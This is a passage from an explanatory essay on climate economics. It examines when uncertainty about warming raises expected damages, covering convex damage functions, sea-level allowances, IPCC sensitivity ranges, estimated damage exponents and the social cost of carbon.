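This total always increases with sensitivity, as Lewandowsky and colleagues claim, but it is convex only while x is below about 0.70. If the adjustment time is 50 years, the discount rate r must therefore be below 1.4% a year, after subtracting any growth in damages as the economy grows. Suppose the adjustment time is 50 years at a sensitivity of 3. Replacing a certain sensitivity of 3 with an even chance of 2 or 4 then lowers expected total discounted harm by about 3% if r is 3%, and raises it by about 4% if r is 0.6%.

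This model is cruder than Roe and Bauman's, and a steeper damage curve or different assumptions about the ocean would move the threshold, but it is enough to show that the claim about discounting doesn't hold in general. The 2014 paper's result holds for the final temperature, and for damages over time when the discount rate is low. At higher rates, it depends on how quickly the climate responds. Wagner and Zeckhauser accept the point about timing, and add that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future.

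### How much higher to build a sea wall

Lewandowsky and colleagues give a second argument that needs no estimate of economic damage. Suppose planners want floods to overtop a sea wall no more often after the sea rises than they do now. If they know exactly how much the sea will rise, they can raise the wall by that amount, but if they are uncertain, they have to raise it by more than the average projection.

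The calculation comes from Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*. Extreme sea levels fit a pattern in which the expected number of floods above height z in a given period is

N = e^((μ − z)/λ).

Here μ is the height that the sea exceeds once per period on average, and λ, the scale parameter, describes how quickly floods become rarer with height. Each rise of λ in the average sea level multiplies the expected number of floods by e (about 2.7). λ is 0.12 metres in Fremantle, in Western Australia, and 0.06 metres in Sydney. Sydney's λ is smaller even though its tidal range is more than twice as large, because λ depends on how much the highest sea levels vary from year to year.

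If the sea at Fremantle is certain to rise by 0.5 metres, floods above a given height become about 64 times as frequent. If it is equally likely to rise by 0.3 or 0.7 metres, they become 12 or 341 times as frequent, an average of 177. The average rise is still 0.5 metres, but planners would have to raise a sea wall by 0.62 metres to keep the expected number of floods over it at its present level.

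For a rise with average Δ and random error ε, the general formula is

allowance = Δ + λ ln E[e^(ε/λ)].

If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the second term is σ²/(2λ). Lewandowsky and colleagues assume an average rise of 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.36, and find that the wall must go up by about 1 metre. That matches a scale parameter close to Fremantle's. With Sydney's scale parameter, the formula gives 1.58 metres.

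These figures depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its width. A bell curve allows rises of any size, and the rare large ones dominate the expected number of floods. Hunter also uses distributions with upper and lower limits, since physical constraints make very large rises by 2100 implausible. If every rise within the limits is equally likely, and the average and standard deviation stay the same, the allowance is 0.84 metres at Fremantle and 0.94 at Sydney. The allowance still exceeds the average rise, but at Sydney the excess is less than half of what it is with the bell curve.

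This result depends on convexity, although Lewandowsky and colleagues say it requires no assumption about convex damages. They are right that it needs no economic damage function, but the expected number of floods is an exponential function of sea-level rise, and exponential functions are convex, so Jensen's inequality applies. The convexity comes from the statistics of storms and tides, for which there are records, so it is better supported than a curve relating warming to economic loss. The result does assume that storms themselves don't change, and it depends on counting floods. Hunter chose the expected number of floods over the probability of at least one because that probability can't exceed 1, so once a flood is nearly certain, the probability hardly changes however many more floods follow.

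### When a lower bottom to the range is bad news

In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5 degrees and a best estimate of 3. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5 and withdrew the best estimate. Freeman and colleagues use one simple distribution for each report to show that lowering the bottom of the range can be bad news, even though it looks like good news.

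| Warming in degrees | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, 2007 report | 0 | 7% | 10% | 66% | 0 | 13% | 4% |
| Chance, 2013 report | 4% | 13% | 10% | 0 | 56% | 13% | 4% |

The second row is a mean-preserving spread of the first, so average warming is 3.12 degrees in both. The noise applies only when warming would have been 3 degrees. It lowers warming by 2.1 degrees with a probability of 6%, lowers it by 1.6 degrees with a probability of 9%, or raises it by 0.32 degrees with a probability of 85%. The upper tail is the same in both rows, but expected harm under the squared rule rises from 10.88 to 11.27.

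The choice of 3.32 for the middle value matters a great deal. The IPCC gave no middle value in its summary, though a chapter of the 2013 report mentions an average of 3.2. If the middle value stays at 3, lowering the bottom of the range reduces the average to 2.94 and expected harm to 10.13. Freeman and colleagues find that the lower bottom raises expected harm once the middle value exceeds about 3.22. With a middle value of 3.25, for example, the average falls to 3.08 but expected harm still rises, to 11.00.

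They also take the withdrawal of the best estimate to mean that the distribution has a flatter peak. If the probability of the likely range stays at 66%, a flatter peak raises the amount society should be willing to pay to avoid warming. If the standard deviation stays fixed instead, the amount rises at first but dips slightly for very flat shapes. Under the squared rule, the amount wouldn't change in this second case, because the rule depends only on the average and the variance.

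Wagner and Zeckhauser estimate the effect of the 2013 change by fitting a lognormal curve to each range. They find that the amount society should pay to keep warming in 2100 below 2 degrees rises from 0.4% to 0.5% of economic output. They treat climate sensitivity as if it were the warming in 2100, so their estimate leaves out the delay that Roe and Bauman describe.

### Why well-being has to be concave

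So far harm has meant lost output, and one dollar lost has counted the same as any other. Freeman and colleagues measure well-being instead. Let y be what a person would consume in some future year without climate change, and let D(T) be the fraction that warming of T degrees destroys. Consumption is then (1 − D(T))y, and well-being is

V(T) = U((1 − D(T))y),

where U is a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Society's willingness to pay today, p, makes the well-being given up now equal to the expected well-being saved later:

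U(y₀) − U(y₀ − p) = E[U(y)] − E[V(T)].

Here y₀ is today's consumption. A mean-preserving spread in warming doesn't change E[U(y)], so it raises p exactly when it lowers E[V(T)]. By the theorem, p rises for every such spread only if V is concave, meaning that the loss of well-being is convex.

To find out when V is concave, Freeman and colleagues differentiate it twice:

V″ = y² D′² U″ − y D″ U′.

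Extra consumption is worth less to a richer person, so U″ is not positive and the first term is negative or zero. The second term is negative when damages are convex. Either risk aversion or convex damages alone can therefore make V concave, as long as the other term is not positive.

For the standard utility function, risk aversion is a single number γ. At γ = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and at γ = 1 utility is the logarithm of consumption. The condition for V to be concave then becomes

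D″ > −γ D′² / (1 − D).

Without risk aversion (γ = 0), a wider range of warming raises expected harm only if damages are convex. With a positive γ, damages can be somewhat concave. Suppose damages are linear, with each degree of warming destroying 10% of consumption, and utility is logarithmic. A certain 3 degrees destroys 30% of consumption. An even chance of 2 or 4 degrees also destroys 30% on average, but because of risk aversion it is as bad for well-being as a certain loss of 30.7%. The damage curve that Freeman and colleagues use becomes concave at very high temperatures, yet with logarithmic utility V is concave throughout.

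Risk aversion adds little curvature when losses are small, because its contribution depends on the square of marginal damage. On the curve that Annan used, 3 degrees of warming costs 2.6% of output, and even with γ = 3, risk aversion adds only about 16% to the curvature there. If damages instead rise with the square root of warming, which is concave, V is concave only where the loss exceeds 1/(1 + γ) of consumption, which is half when γ = 1 and a quarter when γ = 3. Risk aversion can therefore replace convex damages when climate change would make people much poorer. For losses of a few percent, whether uncertainty raises expected harm still depends on the shape of the damage curve.

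### When hotter worlds are also richer

The condition above assumes that warming is independent of economic growth. If the hottest futures are also the richest, the worst damage falls on people who can best afford it, and uncertainty about warming may matter less.

Suppose consumption without climate change will be either two or four times today's, with equal chances, and γ is 3. Warming destroys 4% of consumption at 2 degrees, 9% at 3 and 16% at 4. Whether an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees is worse than a certain 3 degrees depends on how warming is related to growth, even with the same damage curve and distribution of warming. If warming and growth are independent, the uncertainty about warming raises the expected loss of well-being by 21%. If 4 degrees always comes with the poorer future, the uncertainty raises the expected loss by 69%. If 4 degrees always comes with the richer future, the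 uncertainty lowers the expected loss by 27%.

Freeman and colleagues find the same reversal in a simulation with 25,000 draws. Over 50 years, with growth averaging 1.9% a year and γ = 5, uncertainty about warming lowers willingness to pay once the correlation between growth and warming exceeds about 0.4. The reversal does not occur with logarithmic utility, because the logarithm of (1 − D)y is the sum of one term that depends on warming and another that depends on growth.

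The paper leaves open the sign of the correlation between growth and warming. Growth powered by fossil fuels would make it positive, while cheap clean energy could bring fast growth and less warming together. But both possibilities work through emissions. Climate sensitivity is a physical property of the planet, and it's hard to see why it should be higher in futures with faster growth. The reversal is therefore a bigger problem for arguments about uncertain emissions than for the argument about climate sensitivity.

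### Is all news bad news?

The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group that opposes strict limits on emissions, disputed the view of Freeman and colleagues that the lower bottom of the range was bad news. It accepted their mathematics, but noted that the IPCC's statements are too vague to show that the 2013 change was bad. It also asked what would count as good news if a lower bottom is bad, and whether economists would have welcomed a rise in the bottom from 2 degrees to 2.5.

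The first point is correct, as the dependence on the middle value shows. Wagner and Zeckhauser partly answer the second. They say that the 2007 report, which had raised the bottom of the range from 1.5 to 2°C, was probably good news by the same reasoning, and that they would welcome evidence of a milder climate.

The IPCC has since made a change close to the one the Institute imagined. In 2021, its Sixth Assessment Report raised the bottom of the likely range to 2.5 degrees, lowered the top to 4 and restored the best estimate of 3. The table's figures come from fitting a lognormal curve to each range, with a 66% chance of falling inside it and 17% on each side, and then applying the squared rule.

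| Likely range in degrees | Average | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.5 (2007) | 3.28 | 12.9 |
| 1.5 to 4.5 (2013) | 3.07 | 13.1 |
| 2.5 to 4 (2021) | 3.26 | 11.3 |
| 2.5 to 4.5 (the Institute's example) | 3.52 | 13.6 |

On this reading, the 2021 report was good news. Its average is higher than in 2013, but the narrower spread lowers expected damage by more than the higher average raises it. The Institute's example would have been bad news, because the average rises while the top of the range stays the same.

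The objection has some force. If the top of the 2007 range stays at 4.5°C, expected harm rises whether the bottom moves down to 1.5°C or up to 2.5°C, because of the wider spread in the first case and the higher average in the second. But a consistent forecaster can't expect every possible revision to raise the estimate of harm. Today's probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities that future evidence might lead to, weighted by how likely each result is, so today's expected harm must equal the same weighted average of the later figures. If every possible revision would raise it, today's figure is already too low.

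Research can be expected to reduce harm only if people act on what it finds, for instance by cutting emissions further if it shows that warming will be high. Lewandowsky and colleagues are more optimistic in the 2014 paper, where they write that any reduction in uncertainty from further research will mean lower expected damages if emissions continue. Suppose warming will be 2 or 4 degrees with equal chances, and a study will reveal which. Under the squared rule, expected harm is 10 before the study. Afterwards it will be 4 or 16, which still averages 10.

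## How steeply climate damages rise, and what that implies for mitigation

The theorem only asks whether damages are convex, but the size of the effect depends on how convex they are. Economists often write the damage function as a power of warming,

D(T) = aT^n,

where T is warming in degrees, a sets the overall size of the loss, and the exponent n sets how steeply the loss rises. A mean-preserving spread raises expected harm if n is above 1, changes nothing if n is 1, and lowers it if n is between 0 and 1.

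Half the curvature times the variance gives the approximate size of the effect. For a power of warming, the spread raises expected harm by a proportion of about

½n(n − 1)c²,

where c is the standard deviation of warming divided by its average. The coefficient a cancels, so someone who thinks all climate losses are twice as large should expect the same proportional effect. The table gives exact figures for three spreads. The last two columns use the lognormal curves fitted earlier to the IPCC's likely ranges for climate sensitivity, and compare each with a certain sensitivity at the same average.

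| Exponent | Even chance of 2 or 4 degrees | Likely range 1.5 to 4.5 (2013) | Likely range 2.5 to 4 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 39% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 21% | 86% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 170% | 20% |

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity matters more than almost anything else in the calculation if we use the 2013 range and a damage exponent of 3. With the 2021 range and an exponent of 1.5, it adds 2% to expected damages, far less than the disagreement over how much 3 degrees of warming would cost.

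### Evidence for an exponent between 1 and 2

The exponent of 2 became standard through Nordhaus, whose model of climate and the economy sets the lost share of output at φT²/(1 + φT²), which keeps the loss below 100%. In *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change*, Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith (2021) give his coefficient φ as 0.0028388, the same number as in Annan's example, and point out that it rests on damage estimates for warming of up to 3 degrees. They compare it with a coefficient of 0.010038 from a 2017 survey of the literature by Howard and Sterner. At 3 degrees, the two curves give losses of 2.5% and 8.3% of output. The damage estimates determine the coefficient in each curve, but the exponent of 2 is the modeller's choice.

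Estimates that cluster around one temperature can't determine the exponent. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) lists 69 estimates, 28 of them for warming between 2.5 and 3.2 degrees. The 13 at exactly 2.5 degrees average a loss equivalent to 1.7% of income. A curve with any exponent can pass through that point, but its loss at 5 degrees would be 3.4% if the exponent is 1, 6.8% if it is 2, and 13.6% if it is 3.

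Tol fits eight curves to all the estimates and weights each by how well it fits. The article prints two sets of these weights, which differ on whether a straight line or a pure quadratic fits better. The last column of the table gives each curve's steepness at 3 degrees as the exponent of the power curve that would rise at the same proportional rate there.

| Fitted curve | Weight, first set | Weight, second set | Exponent at 3 degrees |
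|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term plus squared term | 19.0% | 20.7% | 1.4 |
| Hyperbolic sine | 18.4% | 17.6% | 1.4 |
| Squared term only | 14.1% | 11.2% | 2.0 |
| Squared term plus sixth power | 13.6% | 11.6% | 2.0 |
| Squared term plus seventh power | 13.5% | 11.5% | 2.0 |
| Straight line | 11.5% | 14.0% | 1.0 |
| Straight line, steeper above 12.8 degrees | 9.8% | 13.3% | 1.0 |
| Exponential | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2 |

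The weighted average exponent is about 1.6 with the first set of weights and 1.5 with the second. Between 73% and 79% of the weight falls on curves that are convex at ordinary levels of warming. But none of the candidates is a power curve with an exponent below 1, so the exercise could not have given any weight to one.

Which curve fits best also depends on the method the original studies used. Among surveys of experts, the straight line fits best. Among studies that simulate the whole economy, the seventh-power curve fits best and the straight line gets a weight of 0.2%. Pooling the studies mixes differences between methods with the effect of warming, since one method may supply most of the estimates at low temperatures and another most of those at high temperatures.

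Comparing losses within a single study avoids this problem. If a study gives a loss of D₁ at T₁ degrees and D₂ at T₂ degrees, the exponent that links them is ln(D₂/D₁)/ln(T₂/T₁). Tol's list has the figures needed to calculate this exponent for two surveys of experts (Nordhaus 1994; Howard and Sylvan 2021) and four economic simulations (Roson and van der Mensbrugghe 2012; McCallum et al. 2013; Kompas et al. 2018; Takakura et al. 2019).

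| Study | Warming in degrees | Loss of income | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 3 and 6 | 3.6% and 6.7% | 0.9 |
| Howard and Sylvan | 3 and 7 | 8.5% and 25.0% | 1.3 |
| Kompas and colleagues | 2 and 4 | 1.1% and 2.8% | 1.3 |
| McCallum and colleagues | 2 and 4 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 1.4 |
| Roson and van der Mensbrugghe | 2.9 and 5.4 | 1.8% and 4.6% | 1.5 |
| Takakura and colleagues | 2 and 6 | 1.1% and 9.1% | 1.9 |

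Five of the six exponents are above 1 and none reaches 2. The experts in Nordhaus's survey gave slightly concave answers. Another study in the list, Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), has a gain of 5.1% at 4.6 degrees and a loss of 4.9% at 9.3 degrees, so no single exponent describes its curve, although the curve bends upward.

### Losses that rise almost in proportion to warming

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) concluded that global losses are close to proportional to warming rather than strongly convex, and much larger than earlier models implied. They related yearly economic growth to yearly temperature across countries, found that growth is highest at an average of about 13°C, and projected this relationship forward.

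Their result may seem odd, because growth in each country follows a curve that falls away ever faster from its peak. Let growth fall by β times the square of the distance from 13°C. If a country has an average temperature of T₀ and warms by w degrees, its growth falls by

β[2(T₀ − 13)w + w²].

The squared term is the same everywhere, but the first term depends on how hot the country already is. At an average of 25°C, 3 degrees of warming gives 72 from the first term and 9 from the second, so the loss is nearly linear in w. In a country at exactly 13°C, only the squared term is left. The total across many hot countries is also nearly linear. Compounding makes losses less convex too. If the shortfall in growth accumulates to x, the lost share of income is 1 − e^(−x), which rises more and more slowly as x grows.

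The shape of the world curve therefore depends on how countries are weighted. Tol applies the growth curve published by Burke and colleagues to each country and averages the effects, weighting each country by its 2015 output. With these weights, the world's average temperature is about 11.4°C, a little below the best temperature for growth, so the world gains from the first 3 degrees of warming and loses at an increasing rate afterwards. Burke and colleagues probably get a straighter line partly because hotter and poorer countries make up a growing share of the world economy in their projections.

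Tol's more basic objection is that regressions of this kind assume a permanently warmer climate lowers growth every year forever, which he argues is inconsistent with the theory of economic growth. Together, these regressions imply that 4.3 degrees of warming would leave the economy 36% smaller in 2100. Studies that relate growth to the *change* in temperature, so that the effect fades, imply a loss of 1.55%. Newell and colleagues (2021) tested 800 specifications by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Only nine passed, and seven of those used the change in temperature.

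The second kind of study also gives a nearly straight line. Adding up Tol's combined estimate degree by degree gives a loss of 0.40T + 0.019T² percent of output, which has an exponent of 1.1 at 3 degrees. The two kinds of regression therefore give damage curves of nearly the same shape, though the size of the loss differs more than twentyfold, and convexity adds little in either.

One of the most prominent later estimates came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), which projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that its results were sensitive to faulty economic data from Uzbekistan.

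For warming of 2 to 4 degrees, the evidence supports mild convexity. An exponent of about 1.5 fits the pooled estimates and most individual studies, though an exponent of 1 is hard to rule out and 2 is towards the upper end of the studies' estimates. The climate literature often compares an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees with a certain 3 degrees. With an exponent of 1.5, the gamble raises expected harm by about 4%, rather than the 11% that the squared rule gives.

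### Above 4 degrees

Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on catastrophic climate risk, thought the quadratic far too mild at high temperatures and added a much higher power of warming to it. van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021), in *The risk-adjusted carbon price*, reproduce a curve of this type that Ackerman and Stanton used in 2012:

D(T) = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.00245T² + 0.000005021T^6.76).

| Lost share of output at | 2 degrees | 3 degrees | 4 degrees | 6 degrees |
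|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's quadratic | 1.1% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Howard and Sterner's quadratic | 3.9% | 8.3% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| Ackerman and Stanton's curve | 1.0% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 50.1% |

The steep curve is almost indistinguishable from Nordhaus's up to 3 degrees, but by 6 degrees its loss is more than five times as large. Uncertainty also matters much more under the steep curve. With an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees, the expected loss is 5.0%, which is 68% higher than the 3.0% loss when warming is certain to be 3 degrees.

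Published estimates of climate damages give little support to a steep sixth-power term. When Tol fits a squared term and a sixth-power term to them, the latter changes the loss by only 0.03% of income at 4 degrees of warming and 0.3% at 6. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg report that Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) looked for thresholds and strong convexity in a similar collection of estimates and found neither.

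But these collections contain very little evidence about high temperatures. Ten of Tol's 69 estimates are for more than 5 degrees, and three of the ten come from Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg's model. The estimates between 5 and 7.2 degrees range from almost no loss to a loss of 25%. Many studies also leave out whole categories of harm. In the eight studies that Tol examines sector by sector, filling these gaps with averages from other studies raises the total loss by an average of 63%. If the missing harms rise faster than the included ones, the true exponent is higher than the fitted one, but we can't tell from these studies whether they do.

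The gap matters because the convexity argument depends heavily on these temperatures. In the widest distribution of the 2014 simulation, warming above 5 degrees contributed most of the expected harm. Nobody has observed an economy at that level of warming, so a large effect of uncertainty rests mainly on a judgement about the damage curve's shape there, including how it behaves as losses become nearly total.

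### Expected harm and the gain from cutting a ton

Even if damages are convex and uncertainty raises expected harm, it takes another step to conclude that society should cut emissions further. The benefit of cutting a ton of emissions is the harm that ton would have caused, which is a marginal quantity. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (Tol, 2022) defines the *social cost of carbon* as this marginal damage and explains that it equals the right tax on emissions when they follow the best possible path.

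Uncertainty can affect total and marginal harm differently. Lemoine (2023) warns that running a climate-economy model many times with random inputs shows the spread of outcomes but may not show how policy should respond to it. The 2014 simulation calculated total harm.

Write warming as

T = B + sQ,

where Q is the emissions that society is deciding about, s is the warming that each unit of emissions causes, and B is background warming that happens whatever society decides. Let harm be aT².

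First, suppose only the background is uncertain, with average b and variance σ². Expected harm is

E[D] = a[(b + sQ)² + σ²].

Uncertainty adds aσ² to expected harm at every level of emissions. Differentiating with respect to Q gives the expected harm from one more unit of emissions, 2as(b + sQ), which doesn't contain σ². The uncertainty therefore doesn't increase the benefit of cutting emissions, even to zero.

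Now suppose the background is known and the response s is uncertain, with average m and variance v. Expected harm is

E[D] = a[(b + mQ)² + vQ²],

and the harm from one more unit is

2am(b + mQ) + 2avQ.

The last term is new and positive, so uncertainty raises the gain from cutting emissions. Each unit of emissions does the most harm when the climate responds strongly, which is also when the planet is already hotter. If the background warming came from past emissions through the same s, the planet is hotter still when the response is strong. In that case, uncertainty raises both the gain from cutting a unit and the expected harm by the proportion v/m².

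For a damage exponent n, uncertainty about s raises the gain from a small cut by about ½n(n − 1)c² if all warming scales with s, the same as for expected harm. Uncertainty about the background changes the gain by about ½(n − 1)(n − 2)c², because the gain depends on marginal damage, which is proportional to warming to the power n − 1. This change is zero for exponents of 1 and 2, positive above 2, and negative between 1 and 2.

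The table shows the fall in expected harm from cutting emissions by 10%, with a = 1. Without the cut, warming is either 3 degrees for certain or equally likely to be 2 or 4 degrees. When the background is uncertain, the cut lowers warming by 0.3 degrees in both cases. When the response is uncertain, it lowers warming from 2 degrees to 1.8 or from 4 degrees to 3.6.

| Exponent | Certain 3 degrees | Uncertain background | Uncertain response |
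|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.5 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 1.710 | 1.710 | 1.900 |
| 3 | 7.317 | 8.217 | 9.756 |

Much of the evidence points to a damage exponent of 1.5. At that exponent, an uncertain background raises expected harm by 4% but slightly lowers the value of cutting emissions, so arguing from expected harm alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about policy.

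Uncertainty about climate sensitivity is of the response kind, because a more sensitive planet warms more for every ton emitted. The argument for extra mitigation therefore still holds where climate researchers use it most. Uncertainty about natural variation in temperature is closer to the background kind, and so is a single country's uncertainty about other countries' emissions.

Uncertainty can still raise the best emissions cut only modestly. Suppose harm is the square of warming, warming is proportional to emissions, and the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. Suppose also that halving emissions would be best if warming without any cut were certain to be 3 degrees. If uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions instead gives an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees without a cut, the best cut is 52.6%. If the uncertainty is only about background warming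 that the cut does not affect, the best cut remains 50%.

A steeper damage curve doesn't always mean a higher carbon price. Tol calculates a social cost of carbon of $29 per ton of carbon for his fitted straight line, $27 for the quadratic and $3 for the exponential, even though the exponential has the largest losses in the distant future. Discounting gives most weight to the moderate warming of the coming decades, when the straight line has the higher marginal damage.

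### How much uncertainty adds to the carbon price

van den Bremer and van der Ploeg calculate the best carbon price in a model of a growing economy where several things are uncertain at once, including climate sensitivity and the amount of carbon in the air. They estimate an exponent of 1.56 from Nordhaus and Moffat's collection, and compare it with an exponent of 2 and with a power curve of 2.54 that approximates Ackerman and Stanton's curve up to 4 degrees. The prices are in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, with a low discount rate that the two economists justify on ethical grounds.

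| Exponent | Price without uncertainty | Price with all uncertainties | Added by climate sensitivity | Added by the carbon stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | $25.5 | $34.1 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | $26.8 | $41.9 | 30% | −1% |
| 2.54 | $45.9 | $87.6 | 61% | −1% |

The last two columns show the difference between an uncertain response and an uncertain background. Random changes in the carbon stock add or remove warming regardless of how much warming a given ton causes. Because warming rises less than proportionally with carbon dioxide, the exponents that matter for the stock are 1, 1.28 and 1.63. Both the formula for an uncertain background and the model give no effect at 1 and a small negative effect at 1.28 and 1.63.

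The figures for climate sensitivity overstate the role of convexity because they don't hold average warming fixed. In the model, climate sensitivity is the fourth power of a quantity that follows a bell curve, so adding uncertainty raises average sensitivity from about 2.5 degrees to 2.8. To a first approximation, this higher average accounts for 57% of the increase at an exponent of 1.56, 43% at 2 and 33% at 2.54. Convexity accounts for the rest, which is roughly 6, 17 and 41 percentage points. The calibration also uses the IPCC's older, wider range, so the 2021 range would give smaller figures.

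The effect is smaller still because the climate takes time to warm. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity adds 9% to the price at the higher discount rate that financial markets imply and with an exponent of 1.56. It would add 31% if the climate reached its final temperature at once.

Marginal damage is proportional to the damage coefficient a, so uncertainty about a does not change expected marginal damage if a has the same average and is independent of everything else. If a tends to be higher when the climate is more sensitive, expected marginal damage rises. In van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's model with an exponent of 1.56, increasing the correlation between a and climate sensitivity from −1 to 1 raises the carbon price from $29.2 to $39.0.

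Risk aversion is another reason uncertainty can raise the value of cutting emissions. Lemoine (2021), in *The Climate Risk Premium*, finds that uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon, counted over 200 years, by more than 20%. The largest part of the increase comes from uncertainty about how warming affects consumption. An earlier working paper, Lemoine (2015), sets out a two-period version of the model in which warming divides consumption by e^(αsT), where s is an uncertain multiplier on warming, α is the uncertain harm per degree, and T now stands for warming before the multiplier. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, warming lowers it by αsT. This loss is linear in s, so uncertainty about s has no effect. With stronger risk aversion, the loss becomes convex in s, and uncertainty raises the value of cutting emissions.

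These models differ in how the uncertainties combine. In the Lemoine working paper, four sources of uncertainty together add $78 per ton of carbon dioxide to the social cost of carbon, more than twice the $34 sum of their separate effects, mainly because the uncertainties about warming and damage reinforce each other. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, study uncertain economic growth and abrupt, irreversible climate changes. Each raises the social cost of carbon sharply alone, but the two together give a value between the separate results. So estimates for different sources of uncertainty can't just be added together.

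The premium for uncertainty also depends on whether later governments can respond to what they observe. Jensen and Traeger note in *Pricing Climate Risk* that the usual simulation method implicitly assumes they can't. When they can, the premium is smaller, because a government that finds the climate is highly sensitive to emissions will cut them faster and avoid some of the worst outcomes.

### Uncertain costs of mitigation

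The cost of mitigation can be convex too. The first cuts are usually the cheapest, so each additional ton tends to cost more to remove. Suppose a government sets a fixed cap on emissions, and the cost of meeting it is the square of the number of tons it has to remove. Removing 40 tons for certain costs 1,600. If economic growth is uncertain, and the government is equally likely to have to remove 30 or 50 tons, the average cost is 1,700.

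Here too, the total expected cost is a poor guide to policy. If emissions without any policy are N tons, the cap is Q and the cost of meeting it is ½k(N − Q)², uncertainty about N raises the expected cost by ½k times the variance of N. But loosening the cap by one ton saves an expected k(E[N] − Q), which doesn't depend on that variance. Uncertainty about N is therefore background uncertainty, and it gives no reason for a looser cap when costs are quadratic. It does give a reason if costs rise more steeply than the square, or if k tends to be high when N is high, for example because the fastest-growing economies are also the hardest to clean up.

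Anyone who uses convex damages to argue for stricter policy also has to ask whether uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions pushes the other way. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, 2021) considers a limit on total emissions instead of a tax equal to marginal damage. The limit is tighter when the response of temperature to emissions is more uncertain, and uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions changes how fast the carbon price should grow.

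## Convexity depends on the scale of measurement

Climate economists usually plot losses against degrees of warming, but they could plot the same losses against the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The curve would have a different shape, so a damage function that is convex on one scale can be concave on another. A mean-preserving spread in warming would also generally change the average amount of carbon dioxide, because the average of a quantity doesn't convert exactly into the average of its logarithm or its square.

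### Degrees or carbon dioxide

Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of warming, so warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration. If climate sensitivity is 3 degrees, doubling the pre-industrial concentration causes 3 degrees of warming, tripling it causes 4.75 and quadrupling it causes 6. The table applies Nordhaus's damage function to these temperatures, as Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014) do in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*.

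| Carbon in the air (pre-industrial = 1) | Warming in degrees | Loss of output | Loss added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 4.75 | 6.0% | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 6.00 | 9.3% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 6.97 | 12.1% | 2.8 points |

Over this range, Nordhaus's damage curve is convex when plotted against temperature. Plotted against carbon, it bends upward at first and then slightly downward, but stays close to a straight line. Golosov and colleagues replace it with an exponential curve that is close to linear between 600 and 3,000 billion tons of carbon.

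For harm equal to warming to the power n, the second derivative with respect to carbon has the same sign as

n − 1 − ln(S/S₀),

where S is the carbon in the air and S₀ the pre-industrial amount. Harm is convex in carbon only while S/S₀ is below e^(n−1). Under the squared rule, that limit is 2.7 times the pre-industrial amount, or 4.3 degrees of warming. With an exponent of 1.5, which fits much of the evidence on climate damages, it is 1.65 times, or 2.2 degrees. Beyond that point, the same losses are convex in warming and concave in carbon.

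Suppose that instead of certainly holding three times the pre-industrial carbon, the air has an even chance of holding two or four times as much. Average carbon stays the same, but average warming falls from 4.75 degrees to 4.5. Expected harm falls by 4% if harm is proportional to warming raised to the power of 1.5, falls by 0.5% if it is proportional to the square of warming, and rises by 13% if it is proportional to the cube. Measured in degrees, this gamble is not a mean-preserving spread, because it lowers average warming as well as widening its range.

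This affects the argument about uncertain future emissions but not the one about climate sensitivity, which holds the amount of carbon fixed and lets warming vary in proportion to sensitivity. Golosov and colleagues assume that well-being is the logarithm of consumption. With their exponential curve, the loss of well-being is then exactly proportional to carbon, so uncertainty about the amount of carbon doesn't change the expected loss.

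### Degrees or feedbacks

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees if nothing else changed. But warming causes further warming, for example by melting ice, which reflects sunlight. If each degree of warming brings a further f degrees, those bring f² more, and so on. The total is

climate sensitivity = 1.2/(1 − f).

If the feedback f is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3.0 degrees. If f is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, its mean is still 0.6, but climate sensitivity is either 2.4 or 4.0 degrees, and the mean rises to 3.2. Roe and Baker (2007) used this relationship in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity have a long upper tail, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) recounts.

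If harm is climate sensitivity raised to any positive power p, it is proportional to (1 − f)^(−p), which is convex in the feedback f. This is true even of the square-root rule, which is concave in degrees. Under that rule, replacing a feedback known to be 0.6 with an even chance of 0.5 or 0.7 raises expected harm from 1.73 to 1.77.

Under the squared rule, the same change raises expected harm from 9 to 10.88. Someone working in degrees would attribute 1.24 of the increase to a higher average and 0.64 to convexity, while someone working in feedbacks would attribute all of it to convexity, since the average feedback hasn't moved. Both are right about the total but divide it differently because they hold different averages fixed.

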